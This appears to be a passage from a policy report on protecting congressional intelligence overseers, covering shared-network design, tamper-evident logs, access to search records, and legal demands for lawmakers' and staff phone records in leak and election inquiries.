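Under Recommendation 3, every party would sign terms before the network started running, covering who owns it, who monitors it, how people report incidents and who is accountable. Recommendation 4 is a quarterly review to catch problems that the terms missed. Recommendation 5 is to avoid giving one officer both operational control of the network and a second kind of oversight. The CIA has redacted what the second kind was, but it was probably security monitoring. Under Recommendation 6, the Office of Security would fix flaws promptly. The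 CIA had taken five months to repair the RDINet search tool after learning of the fault.

Signed terms would have removed the main excuse the Board gave for the five employees. But all four recommendations are instructions to the CIA. The Board wanted copies of the signed agreement kept in three CIA offices and did not ask that the committee attend the quarterly reviews. Recommendation 5 would divide the work between two officers who both answer to the CIA's director. The Board complained that nobody had shown it a rule on when a document passes from one party to the other, but it did not propose one.

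The recommendations also would not physically stop an administrator from opening the committee's drive. Panetta had already promised in writing to limit access to it, so a new design should make that promise harder to break.

### Whose building

Congress has its own vaults and secure rooms, so committees do not always need to use an agency's building. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate's security office approves equipment for transmitting classified information. In the House, the security office and a technical team from the Capitol Police can sweep rooms before sensitive meetings. A committee that receives copies in its own vault decides when to read them and who is in the room.

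An agency can reasonably resist sending its most sensitive files to the committee, since each extra copy gives foreign spies another target. RDINet alone held millions of unredacted documents. But an agency that keeps the files also controls the committee's access to them.

In September 2025 political appointees cancelled a visit by Senator Mark Warner, the Senate committee's vice chairman, to the Virginia headquarters of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. Warner (2025) says in *Statement of the Senate Vice Chair of the Intelligence Committee* that he had arranged weeks earlier to meet career employees there. Laura Loomer, the activist who had campaigned against the signers of the 2019 impeachment letter, learned of the unpublicized visit and attacked Warner and the agency's director over it. Warner says the appointees were responding to her criticism,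 and that he had held more than a dozen similar sessions under presidents of both parties. This is his account, and he had not planned to inspect records. Still, if officials can cancel the vice chairman's visit, they can probably turn away an aide with an appointment to read files.

Officials can also give overseers access but make their work very slow. In February 2026 the Justice Department invited members of Congress to read less heavily redacted files from its investigations of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. Members had to read these law enforcement files in a department annex on the department's computers, much as Senate staff had read intelligence files on RDINet. Raskin, Garcia and Jayapal (2026), three senior House Democrats, complained that the annex had four computers and opened only during business hours. The department barred their staff from the building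 and made members take notes on paper it supplied.

The three estimated that checking 3.5 million pages on four computers would take at least 7.5 years. That is about a page a minute on each computer, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. Twenty computers would cut the time to 18 months. The estimate overstates the delay, because nobody investigating a particular question would read every page. A charter should still set the number of computers and the opening hours.

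The reading room should be in Congress by default. If the committee agrees to read especially sensitive records in the agency's building, the committee's own security director should control the inner door and the list of people who may enter. The agency should be able to close the room only for a physical emergency, and should have to give the chair and vice chair its reasons in writing the same day.

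### Whose computers

Representative Pramila Jayapal read Epstein files at the annex on the morning of February 10, 2026. About 23 hours later, Attorney General Pam Bondi testified to the House Judiciary Committee, and photographers caught a page in her binder headed "Jayapal Pramila Search History". The page gave the numbers and short descriptions of at least eight files, according to CBS News' *Bondi had list of a Democratic lawmaker's Epstein files "search history"*. Jayapal confirmed to NOTUS that the list was accurate. She believed Bondi had wanted to know which emails members would ask about.

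The department had told members only that it would "keep a log of the dates and times of all members' reviews", according to a letter from House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026). Axios' *Dems tell DOJ to "immediately cease" Epstein files "spying"* (2026) reports that, after the photograph appeared, a spokesperson said the department recorded every search on its computers to keep victims' details from getting out. That is a plausible reason to keep a log, since investigators would have wanted to know who had opened the file if a victim's name had leaked. It does not explain why the attorney general took a summary of one member's reading to a hearing at which that member would question her.

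House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said he did not think it was "appropriate for anybody to be tracking that". Representative Jamie Raskin asked the department's inspector general to investigate, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Key Democrat accuses the Justice Department of 'spying' on lawmakers*. On February 13 he and two colleagues asked Bondi to commit in writing to stop the tracking and to develop a new procedure with them. On March 19 they wrote that she had not done so. They also alleged that the department was keeping records of members' handwritten notes, but the photographs do not prove this.

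The committee should own the terminals its people use to read and write. The agency could run a separate server that holds its documents and sends copies to the committee's machines, but it would not install software on those machines. The agency could fairly object to connecting a terminal it had never inspected, so technicians from both sides could examine each one before its first use, remove its wireless equipment and put numbered seals on the case. They would repeat the inspection after any repair.

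### Who runs the network

Whoever runs a network can restrict what passes through it. The executive sends classified information to both chambers over CAPNET, which The Daily Beast calls the Capitol Network. On Monday, June 23, 2025, the executive posted a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. CNN and The New York Times reported parts of it the next afternoon. Administration officials then said they planned to limit what they posted there, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). One told Axios that information leaked "almost as soon as we put [it] on CAPNET".

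The timing gave the administration a reason to look at Congress, but it was weak evidence that the leak came from there, because executive officials had the assessment too. ABC News (2025) reported that the administration had not publicly alleged that the leak came from CAPNET and that the extent of the planned limit was unclear. Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025) quotes Johnson as saying there would be "a price to pay" for the leak. But on June 27, Crawford and Himes (2025), the House committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat, told the Justice Department and the FBI that they knew of no evidence about who was responsible. In the same letter, they promised to review their committee's own controls and said they expected intelligence agencies to keep sending complete and timely reports, as the law requires.

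A charter could reduce this dependence by requiring a second delivery route. If the executive stopped posting a type of document, it would have to send those documents to the committee's vault by courier within a day. It could still break the rule, but it could no longer blame a network problem for the failure to deliver.

The network's administrator also needs limits. An administrator's account can normally open other people's folders and change who may read them. In January 2014 a CIA IT worker used such an account to search all of RDINet. Having a second CIA employee approve the search would not have helped much, because both would have been working for the same lawyers.

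Two-person administration works better if the two people come from different branches of government. A CIA technician who wanted to change the permissions on a folder would enter the command, and the system would hold it until a technician employed by Congress approved it with a separate credential. The two sides could approve in advance routine jobs such as restarting a server or installing a tested patch. Opening the committee's storage, creating an administrator's account or switching off a log would always need both technicians.

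Under this arrangement, the CIA could not have secretly searched the committee's drive through the network's normal controls, because it would have had to tell the committee's technician what it wanted to find. That technician might still approve everything without looking, or both sides' technicians might be away when the system failed at night. Someone with physical access to the server might also be able to bypass its software, so the server room needs two locks, and each side should hold the key to one.

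### Who holds the encryption keys

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, which is a long secret number, can read it. The committee could encrypt its notes and drafts and keep the key itself. The agency's technicians could then back up the files and replace a broken disk without being able to read anything on it.

The system has to encrypt the names of files and folders too, because the CIA's first search of RDINet in 2014 looked for file names. The committee also needs its own search index, encrypted with its own key, instead of a shared one like RDINet's.

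Even perfectly secure storage would not have protected the staff's emails, because the Cyber Blue Team reconstructed them from data that the CIA's monitoring software had already collected. A computer must decrypt a file before a person can read it, and software on that computer may be able to copy the text then. The committee therefore gains little from holding the encryption key if the agency controls the computer.

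If the committee lost its only encryption key, it would lose its work. Technicians can split a backup key into three parts so that any two restore it and one alone reveals nothing. The chair, the vice chair and the chamber's security office could each hold one part. RDINet gave majority and minority staff separate drives, and such drives should have separate keys, because the minority may need protection from the majority as well as from the agency.

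One drawback of storage the agency cannot inspect is that a disloyal aide could hide stolen documents there. The agency could still control what leaves the room by checking printouts and blocking removable drives. Investigators could open the storage under the procedure for suspected breaches described below.

### Who keeps the logs

A log helps settle an argument only if neither side can secretly edit it. A CIA administrator could open a committee file and then delete the entry recording it, or a committee technician could delete an entry to protect an aide. A hash chain, a simple technique from computer science, makes such deletions visible.

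A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and even a small change almost always produces a different one. In a hash chain, the system calculates each fingerprint from the new log entry and the previous fingerprint, so each one depends on every earlier entry.

The example below uses a toy version simple enough to check by hand. Each entry has a code number. Its fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the code and dividing by 101. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

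| Log entry | Code | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 Administrator logs in | 17 | 0 × 7 + 17 = 17 | 17 |
| 09:05 Administrator opens the committee's folder | 42 | 17 × 7 + 42 = 161 | 60 |
| 09:11 Administrator copies a file | 63 | 60 × 7 + 63 = 483 | 79 |
| 09:20 Administrator logs out | 25 | 79 × 7 + 25 = 578 | 73 |

Suppose the system sends the final fingerprint, 73, to a computer in the Capitol. The administrator later deletes the 09:11 entry and recalculates the rest. The last line becomes 60 × 7 + 25 = 445, which leaves a remainder of 41. The committee sees that 41 doesn't match its own copy, 73, and knows that someone has changed the log.

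The toy function has only 101 possible fingerprints, so a cheat could quickly forge an entry with the right fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used function, has about 10^77 possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

The committee needs its own copy of the fingerprints because an administrator who controlled the whole chain could delete an entry, recalculate every later fingerprint and leave a log that looked consistent. If the committee received a fingerprint only once an hour, the administrator could still rewrite anything logged since the last one. The system should send a fingerprint about every minute, and both sides should investigate if the fingerprints stop arriving. Each side should also store an encrypted copy of the complete log, since a fingerprint can show that an entry has changed but can't restore the original.

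A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when it was recorded. If an intruder has taken over the terminal, the software may record a false event or nothing at all, and the chain will preserve the false record. The log also will not show that someone photographed the screen, copied a name onto paper or looked over an investigator's shoulder. The reading room therefore needs terminal inspections, lockers for phones and cameras, and a door that the committee controls.

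### Who may read the logs, and when

Security officials have good reasons for wanting detailed logs. After WikiLeaks published a huge collection of US government documents in 2010, agencies came under pressure to watch their networks more closely. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), Corin Stone of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told Congress that the FBI and CIA tracked the specific information people opened and looked for suspicious behavior such as excessive downloads. A log can narrow a leak inquiry from hundreds of people to a few. It can also help an innocent aide who might otherwise struggle to prove they never opened the leaked document.

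Committee investigators read thousands of files as part of their job, so an alarm set for a CIA analyst could go off every day. A list of what they read also reveals what they are investigating. Intelligence agencies face the same problem with their own searches. In November 2026, they were dealing with an intrusion into an unclassified system they used to analyze public information. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media* cites a security adviser who explained that access to analysts' searches could reveal American intelligence priorities and blind spots.

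Raskin and colleagues wanted the Justice Department to stop monitoring or recording members' searches "under any circumstances". They had argued in their February letter that the tracking violated the Speech or Debate Clause. A complete ban would protect members' lines of inquiry, but it is hard to defend on a network that contains informants' names. If a document leaked, nobody could find out which accounts had opened it, and the agency would have a strong argument for refusing to share the next one.

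A better rule would keep the detailed records but lock them, so that neither the agency nor the committee could read them alone.

| Record | Who can see it routinely | When investigators can see more |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ins, amount copied or printed, attempts to attach a device | Agency security staff and the committee's security director | They need no further permission |
| Titles of documents opened, search terms | Nobody | After a specific incident, if both keyholders agree |
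| Text of notes, drafts and emails | Nobody, and the log does not copy it | Only if the chair and vice chair consent in writing |

The agency's inspector general and the committee's security director would each hold one of the two keys to the locked records. A request would have to describe a suspected incident and name the document and dates involved. The answer would cover only that document and those dates, and would use code numbers for people until there was a reason to identify someone. The Cyber Blue Team took a similar precaution in 2014, when it replaced the names of Senate staff in its final report with identifiers. The keyholders would also record every search of the locked log in the hash chain, so that neither side could later hide one.

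The leak of the Iran assessment would justify a request under this rule. Investigators could ask which CAPNET accounts had opened the document between Monday evening and Tuesday afternoon. If no congressional account had opened it, that would be good evidence that the leak came from somewhere else. If 30 had, investigators would have a list of possible sources but no proof that any of them leaked it.

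A request for everything Jayapal had read the day before a hearing would fail, because it would name a person but no incident. The CIA lawyers' request of January 2014 is a harder case, because they limited it to the Panetta Review. Under the proposed rule, that request might well have succeeded, but only after the CIA had explained its suspicion to the committee's security director. Brennan and Feinstein would then have spoken before the search instead of after it.

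The two keyholders could name a cleared retired judge in advance to decide any disputes between them within a few days. The government might argue that an outsider cannot order it to share or withhold security information, so both branches should accept the judge's role in the signed terms.

The terms also need a date for deleting the locked records. Old records can help solve past leaks, but they also give a later administration a complete history of what its critics have read, which AI tools can now summarize in minutes. A reasonable compromise would be to keep them until two years after the investigation ends, or longer for any inquiry still open.

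### When a document becomes the committee's

The CIA and the committee fell out over the 926 documents in 2010 because they had never agreed what counted as delivery.

A transfer procedure could settle when the committee takes ownership of its copy of a document. The agency would finish its privilege review and then place the document in a delivery folder. The system would copy it to the committee's storage and give both sides a receipt with the date and the document's digital fingerprint. The copy would belong to the committee from then on. If the agency later removed or altered a document, the committee could identify it by comparing its files with the receipts.

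The agency will still make mistakes, so it needs a way to ask for a document back. It could send the committee written notice within, say, 30 days. The committee would then lock its copy, and the agency would preserve the original while the chair, the vice chair and the White House tried to reach an agreement. RDINet offers a small precedent. According to the CIA report, Senate staff obtained a privileged spreadsheet listing CIA videos in April 2013 and then agreed with the agency to destroy it. That resolved the matter peacefully, but an agency under investigation should not normally ask for evidence to be destroyed. Locking the file would protect the privilege and keep the record.

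The Panetta Review raises a different problem because the CIA did not mean to deliver it to the staff who found it. Under these rules, it would have had no receipt, so the staff would have known something was wrong. They should lock the copy and tell the committee's lawyer, who would notify the agency within a few days. The agency would have to preserve its own copy and could not punish anyone for using the search tool it had provided. The staff would lose the advantage of secrecy, but they would no longer need to carry a printout to Capitol Hill for fear the document might disappear.

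### Who investigates a suspected breach

The signed terms first have to define a breach. The security directive that applied to RDINet counted "need-to-know violation" and "administrative deviation" as security incidents. That is too broad for a shared network, because the executive claims the right to decide what an overseer needs to know, so an agency could call almost any unwelcome reading a breach. For the committee's network, the term should cover evidence that a document has reached an unauthorized person, or that someone has bypassed a technical control or entered the other side's storage without permission.

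Congress can already investigate its own staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate's security office investigates suspected violations by Senate employees and may refer intentional ones to the Ethics Committee, the Justice Department or both. The House Sergeant at Arms has a similar role. Neither office can discipline a CIA technician. The CIA's inspector general can investigate the technician, but in 2014 he could not examine the conduct of Senate staff. Each inquiry therefore covered only part of what happened on the network.

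For a shared network, the chamber's security office and the agency's inspector general should investigate together. The agency's ordinary security staff could still act in an emergency. If a terminal seemed to be copying thousands of files to an unknown device, they could disconnect the terminal at once, but they could not read the committee's files to find out why. They would have to preserve the logs and call the committee's security director within an hour. The chair and vice chair would receive a written account within a day.

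If the joint team needed to see notes or emails, the chamber's security officer would read them and pass on only what concerned the suspected breach. The committee might be tempted to protect its aide if the suspect was one, so the inspector general could object to anything the officer withheld and take the dispute to the retired judge.

The committee also needs to be able to keep working during a dispute with the agency. In January 2014 Feinstein promised that her staff would stay off the CIA's computers while the two sides argued. A later committee should have a spare terminal and a second copy of its documents in its own vault, so that the agency cannot stop an investigation by reporting a problem with one account.

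## Handling leak inquiries and demands for phone and email records

Even when a committee controls its own terminals and logs, phone companies keep records of its calls. In 2002, the FBI asked Senate committee members to hand over their phone logs. In 2017, prosecutors looking for the sources of two newspaper stories sought records from phone and internet companies instead, and court orders barred many of those companies from telling the people concerned.

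### How investigators get the records

Federal prosecutors have three main ways to make a company hand over a customer's records. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice’s Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024) sets out what each requires.

| Legal demand | What it can obtain | What the prosecutor must show |
|---|---|---|
| Grand jury subpoena | Name, address and payment details; logs of calls and texts | Nothing in advance. No judge approves it, and the grand jury need not know about it. |
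| Court order under the Stored Communications Act | Who emailed whom, and when | Specific facts giving a judge reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
| Search warrant | The text of emails and messages, including subject lines | Probable cause |

A company that receives one of these demands may tell its customer, who can then ask a court to block or narrow it. To prevent that, a prosecutor can ask a judge for a nondisclosure order. The judge must find reason to believe that telling the customer would endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardize the investigation. The company then hands over the records without telling the customer, and it has little reason to contest a demand the customer doesn't know about.

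Notice of a demand for records can change the result by giving those affected a chance to contest it. In 2020, prosecutors sought a CNN reporter's email records and sent the demand for the work account to CNN's parent company, which ran its email. The company went to court, and the Justice Department agreed to narrow the demand. When lawyers for The New York Times learned of a similar demand for its reporters' records, the department withdrew it after discussions with them. The congressional staff whose records prosecutors sought in 2017 had no notice at the time, so they could not contest the demands.

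### What a call log gives away

Toll records don't show what was said on a call, but they can identify a source. Suppose a committee aide is investigating a secret program, and the phone company's log for one week includes these calls.

| Call | Length | What an investigator could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8:50 a.m.: a former contractor on the program calls the aide | 2 minutes | The contractor approached the committee |
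| Monday, 9:15 p.m.: the aide calls the contractor at home | 47 minutes | They had a long talk outside office hours |
| Tuesday, 9:05 a.m.: the aide calls a lawyer who represents whistleblowers | 12 minutes | The contractor may be about to make a formal complaint |
| Wednesday, 10:30 a.m.: the aide calls the committee's chief counsel | 20 minutes | The committee may be taking up the matter |
| Thursday, 4:40 p.m.: a reporter calls the aide | 1 minute | The aide may know something about a story |

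Suppose a committee aide's phone records show five calls, the last to a reporter who received a leak. An investigator looking into the leak needs only that call, and even that proves little, because the aide may have declined to comment. The other four reveal the committee's source and how far its inquiry has progressed. Federal law lets executive branch employees take evidence of wrongdoing to Congress without telling their agencies, but that right protects them much less if the executive can learn of the meeting from phone records.

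### The demands of 2017 and 2018

In the spring and summer of 2017, CNN, The New York Times and The Washington Post published articles containing classified information. The Justice Department opened four investigations, two of which reached Congress. Both concerned stories in the Post, including one about the government's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign.

According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, prosecutors demanded records of 2 members of Congress and 43 people who had been congressional staff when the articles appeared. They issued nearly all the demands between September 2017 and March 2018. Both members were Democrats, while 21 of the staff worked for Democrats, 20 worked for Republicans and 2 held nonpartisan jobs. The office named none of them, but The Intercept (2024) reported that Representatives Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell,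 who both served on the House committee, had acknowledged that the department subpoenaed Apple for their data. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ admonished for subpoenaing records of aides and reporters, including Patel* cites court documents to identify one of the staff as Kash Patel, who later became director of the FBI.

Prosecutors chose most of the staff because those staff had read the classified information shortly before it appeared in the press. In the Page inquiry, about 155 people had or might have had access. Agents began with executive branch employees, then learned that the department had let at least 6 members and 22 staff read some of the material that spring. Hours after that reading, one of the story's reporters had asked the FBI for comment on related information. Executive officials had had access for much longer, so the timing suggested that the leak came from Congress.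 Prosecutors demanded the records of all 22 staff and decided to look at the members only if those records produced no suspect.

In the other inquiry, more than 200 people had access to the information, and prosecutors demanded records of 32 staff, 11 of whom were also among the 22. Twenty-seven of the 32 were on a list of readers supplied by the agency whose secret had leaked. A committee employee had named four more as people briefed on the subject. The employee also told the FBI that two Democratic members might be leaking, which helped persuade prosecutors to seek the members' records. Prosecutors did not question the employee closely until they had issued nearly all the demands that relied on this account. They then found that the employee had little basis for it.

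Access and timing can reasonably justify questioning someone, but they are weak grounds for taking a list of everyone that person called. Even if a different aide had leaked each of the two stories, 41 of the 43 would have been innocent. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General wrote that dozens of staff became subjects of a criminal investigation "for doing nothing more than performing constitutionally authorized oversight". Agents had also matched several phone numbers and email addresses to the wrong person, so companies handed over information about other staff, several spouses and a member's child.

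One former committee employee seemed a likely source of the leak because the employee's phone had been in contact with all three reporters who wrote the stories, from just before the employee read the classified material until shortly after publication. Prosecutors obtained search warrants for the employee's Apple and Google accounts, including the contents of messages. They did not interview the employee until mid-2020, when the employee explained that the contacts with two of the reporters had begun well before the leak, which phone records confirmed. The department concluded that the employee "likely did not leak" the information. It charged nobody with disclosing classified information in any of the four investigations.

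The inspector general found no evidence that the career prosecutors had acted from political motives or to retaliate. The nearly even party split among the congressional staff whose records they sought supports that finding. The prosecutors also investigated the executive branch thoroughly. For the second inquiry and related ones, they interviewed more than 96 current and former officials, reviewed over 75,000 text messages from FBI phones and sought records of more than 175 phone and online accounts. Much less is known about what the prosecutors' superiors wanted, because former Attorney General William Barr and former Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein declined to be interviewed.

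### What the judges were told

The department obtained 40 nondisclosure orders for these demands. Each order that the inspector general's staff examined had an initial term of one year. Prosecutors renewed about 30 of them, and some stayed in force for up to four years. The order covering the two members ran from February 2018 to January 2021.

Prosecutors did not tell the judge in any of the applications that the accounts belonged to members of Congress or their staff, and Department policy did not require them to. They justified secrecy in general terms that would have given a judge no reason to consider the separation of powers. In one representative application, they warned that suspects might avoid traveling to the United States and that the scheme probably involved "foreign-based coconspirators".

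The renewals were no more specific. In August 2021, a year after the department concluded that the former committee employee was probably innocent, prosecutors renewed an order covering that person's accounts. They did not tell the judge about that conclusion, and the press had already reported the demands. Prosecutors may have had a good reason to renew part of the order, because it also covered people in a related inquiry that was still open, but they could have dropped the employee's accounts from it.

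Reporters had better protection than Congress did. Before seeking a reporter's records, prosecutors had to try all other reasonable methods and get the attorney general's approval. They needed no supervisor's approval to seek congressional records, although they did consult supervisors and the Public Integrity Section, which specializes in political corruption. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General pointed out that this difference arguably encouraged prosecutors to seek congressional records first. In the one inquiry that reached both groups, prosecutors demanded congressional records about three years before reporters' records.

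The office recommended that the department consider when its leaders must know in advance about a demand for congressional records, when a judge must be told whose records a secrecy order covers, and when prosecutors must first exhaust other methods. The department had already begun requiring approval from the Public Integrity Section and the local US attorney in November 2023. In September 2024 it added requirements to notify the attorney general in advance and to tell the judge whose records were covered. It did not require prosecutors to exhaust other methods first, or adopt guidance on when congressional records are worth seeking.

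The Justice Department's protections for legislative overseers are internal policies, so a new attorney general can withdraw them. Pam Bondi withdrew the department's protections for reporters in 2025. Protections for overseers would be safer in a statute.

### Arctic Frost

The FBI's inquiry into efforts to overturn the 2020 election, called Arctic Frost, became special counsel Jack Smith's case against Trump. Investigators subpoenaed the toll records of 20 current or former Republican members of Congress, according to Senator Chuck Grassley (Associated Press, *Republican lawmakers grill telecom officials over phone records access in Trump investigation*, 2026). Eight were sitting senators who received no notice.

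Smith's team wanted to trace contacts between Trump, his allies and the lawmakers Trump was pressing to stop Congress from certifying his defeat. Smith told lawmakers in a deposition that his team would have obtained Democrats' records "if Donald Trump had chosen to call a number of Democratic senators". Michael Romano, a former prosecutor of Capitol rioters, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that collecting toll records was routine and had not harmed the senators.

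Smith had a better reason for choosing these people than prosecutors had in 2017, because he was looking for particular calls rather than searching everyone who had read a document. But the calls concerned how members would vote, which is close to the center of what the Speech or Debate Clause protects. Romano's point about harm covers only the senators, not anyone else who called them in confidence during the same days.

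*Phone Company Executives Reveal Why They Complied with Jack Smith’s Secret Subpoenas*, an article by Richardson from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that the department knew of the constitutional question. Before approving the subpoenas, John Keller, then head of the Public Integrity Section, warned of "some litigation risk" that taking records of a member's legislative calls would violate the Clause. A lawyer for AT&T asked Smith's team whether a subpoena for Senator Ted Cruz's records raised such a question, but the company received no answer. Verizon and T-Mobile complied with their subpoenas. Senators complained that Verizon's contract with the Senate had required it to give notice of demands concerning official lines.

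Companies are a poor safeguard partly because they may not realize that a customer is a member of Congress. AT&T turned over the records of Kevin McCarthy, the former House speaker. Its general counsel explained that its database contained more than 2,000 people with that name. AT&T has since begun building a list of members' phone numbers.

In July 2026 Grassley made the more serious allegation that Justice Department records showed Smith's team had reviewed the contents of text messages sent by 44 members of Congress, including his own. Townhall's *ACLJ Sues the FBI to Expose Its Lies and Spying* (2026), a column promoting a conservative legal group's lawsuit against the FBI, contrasts this with Smith's sworn denial that the records he requested for a member included the content of texts. Both statements could be true if investigators found the messages on recipients' phones. It would still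 be unclear who had checked the messages for privileged material before the team read them.

### The law of November 2025 and its repeal

On November 12, 2025, Trump signed a spending law with a Senate provision responding to Arctic Frost. Lawfare's *The Law Allowing Senators to Sue Over Phone Searches* explains that the provision let senators sue if nobody notified them when a company received a subpoena for their data or their staff's. It applied retroactively to January 2022, so it covered the eight senators. Bloomberg Government reported that a court could award at least $500,000 for each violation, provided the senator was not the target of the investigation.

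John Thune, the Senate majority leader, defended the provision as a remedy for senators harmed by "weaponization by the Justice Department", according to CBS News. Representative Joe Morelle, a Democrat, called it a "self-serving, self-dealing" scheme at taxpayers' expense, PBS reported, and House Republicans who disliked Smith's inquiry also thought officials should not profit from it. A week after Trump signed the provision, the House voted 426 to 0 to repeal it.

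The Senate did not act on that bill. On January 22, 2026, the House voted 427 to 0 to attach a repeal to a spending package that the Senate needed to pass to avoid a partial shutdown (Bloomberg Government, *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe*, 2026). Trump signed the package, H.R. 7148, on February 3 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 7148 Signed into Law*, 2026). The signed package included the repeal (Office of Sen. Martin Heinrich, *Heinrich’s Repeal of the ‘Arctic Frost’ Provision Signed into Law*, 2026).

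The right to damages therefore lasted less than three months. It is less clear whether the duty to notify senators also ended. The bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) passed in November would have removed the whole section, including the notice requirement. NOTUS's *House Jams Senate With Measure Stripping Senators’ Abilities to Sue* describes the January amendment as ending the ability to obtain damages. The section had also replaced an older law on Senate data, which Sewell's (2025) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-16* proposed to restore. Charter drafters should write a new notice rule rather than assume that either version survives.

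Even at full strength, the law would have given the overseers of a secret program little protection. It did not cover the House, and its exception for targets could have excluded leak inquiries, where investigators may treat everyone who read the document as a suspect. A fixed award to the legislator is open to criticism as self-dealing and does not help a source whose number appears in the phone log. A better remedy would bar investigators from using the records and make them pay the legal costs of challenging the demand.

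Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the eight, sued Smith anyway on September 30, 2026. She alleges that his office unconstitutionally subpoenaed her records as a member of Congress (Roll Call, *Blackburn sues Jack Smith over phone records*, 2026). She also challenges his appointment (Walker, *Jack Smith faces new lawsuit over congressional phone records*, 2026). If the court reaches the constitutional claim, it may have to decide whether the Clause protects records held by a phone company.

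### What the courts have protected

The strongest precedent for legislators arose from the FBI's search of Representative William Jefferson's office in the Rayburn House Office Building in May 2006. Agents investigating bribery, who had a warrant, spent a night going through his papers and copied his computers' hard drives. They refused his lawyer's request to be present.

In *United States v. Rayburn House Office Building* (2007), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FBI's search of Representative Jefferson's office had violated the Speech or Debate Clause because agents looked through legislative papers before he could say which ones were privileged. The judges accepted that the FBI could search a member's office for evidence of a crime. Jefferson was entitled to get the privileged papers back, but the government could keep the rest. Under this ruling, a member has the right to object before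 the executive reads legislative papers, even if the executive never uses them in court.

In 2023 the same court ruled on the phone records of Representative Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican. The FBI had seized his phone in August 2022 and copied its contents while investigating the effort to overturn the 2020 election. Perry claimed that the Clause protected some 2,000 messages and other records, many of them about his own inquiries into election fraud. The trial judge had held that a member's informal fact-finding, without a committee's authority, was never a legislative act, while Perry argued that it always was. The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions and told the trial court to examine each communication. Another judge then gave prosecutors access to most of the disputed records.

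The Perry ruling gives a committee a practical reason to authorize its investigations in writing. An aide who calls a former contractor as part of an authorized inquiry has a stronger claim to privilege than one who calls out of curiosity, but may need to prove years later that the call was part of that inquiry.

Neither case settled what happens when a company holds the records. Jefferson and Perry could object to the searches because agents had come for their belongings, but someone whose provider is under a nondisclosure order cannot object to a demand they don't know about. After *Rayburn*, the Justice Department required prosecutors to consult its Public Integrity Section before searching a place likely to contain legislative papers, but until 2023 they did not have to do so before demanding a member's records from a company.

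One appeals court has ruled on records held by a company, and it ruled against the member. In 2015 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, considered a warrant for Representative Chaka Fattah's Gmail account. It held that the Clause limits how prosecutors may use privileged documents as evidence but does not stop them from obtaining the documents. That rule would protect a legislator on trial but not a source whom the agency identifies from the emails and quietly dismisses. An overseer's protection may therefore depend on which court hears the dispute. Blackburn filed in Tennessee, where neither ruling binds the judge.

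### Why overseers cannot be exempt

Congress sometimes employs people who betray its trust. James Wolfe, the Senate committee's director of security, was responsible for protecting the secrets the executive sent it. Prosecutors demanded his phone records in the Page inquiry because he knew the information that had leaked. The records showed extensive contact with a journalist who had previously published sensitive information that the FBI feared Wolfe had provided. In October 2017 the department opened a separate investigation, during which agents secretly copied his phone.

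Wolfe pleaded guilty in October 2018 to one count of making a false statement to the FBI about his repeated contacts with reporters. A judge sentenced him to two months in prison. Prosecutors never charged him with disclosing classified information, so the case does not prove that he leaked a secret. It still shows why Congress cannot simply investigate itself, since a committee that suspected a leak would normally have turned to its security director, the position Wolfe held.

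Like a ban on reading-room logs, a complete exemption would give agencies a reason to withhold documents and make it hard for innocent staff to clear themselves.

Investigations of overseers can also start from their criticism of the executive. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans or former intelligence officers, released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. The six included Senator Mark Kelly, who serves on the Senate intelligence and armed services committees, and Representative Jason Crow, who serves on the House intelligence committee. The Pentagon accused Kelly, a retired Navy captain, of undermining military discipline and tried to lower his retirement rank. The lawmakers replied that they had stated the law accurately and that the administration was punishing them for speaking. In February 2026 a Washington grand jury refused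 to indict them, and a judge blocked the Pentagon's action against Kelly while his lawsuit proceeded.

Neither that dispute nor Arctic Frost involved a leak of classified information, so a procedure that applied only to leak inquiries would miss both. The procedure should cover any criminal or security investigation in which the executive seeks the records of a member or employee of the oversight body.

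### A procedure for a leak inquiry

Leak investigations normally start when the agency that owns the secret sends the Justice Department a crimes report, the same kind of notice the CIA sent about Senate staff in 2014. The agency should list everyone who had access, both on its own staff and in Congress, and then have no further part in choosing suspects. Career prosecutors in a unit such as the Public Integrity Section should write a recommendation on any demand for an overseer's records, because they are less likely to act on a political grudge. The attorney general or deputy should then have to sign the demand personally, which makes it easier for Congress to hold a named official responsible.

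Prosecutors should have to check the executive branch's own phone and email records and interview its employees before turning to Congress. They did much of this in 2017 without being required to, but a rule would prevent a future team from starting with Congress because it was easier.

Prosecutors should need a judge's approval, not just a subpoena, to obtain an overseer's records, even toll records. Their application should state that the account belongs to an overseer, whether that person is investigating the agency that reported the leak, what other steps prosecutors have tried, and any facts that weaken their case. In 2018, the last requirement would have made them disclose that they had not yet tested their main witness against the two members.

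The judge should apply one of two standards, depending on how much of the phone record prosecutors want. If their only evidence is access and timing, they could ask whether an overseer's phone was in contact, during a short period, with the reporters who wrote the story. In the aide's example week, the answer would include the Thursday call from the reporter and leave out the contractor. To get the full log, prosecutors would need evidence against that particular person. The contents of messages would still require a warrant.

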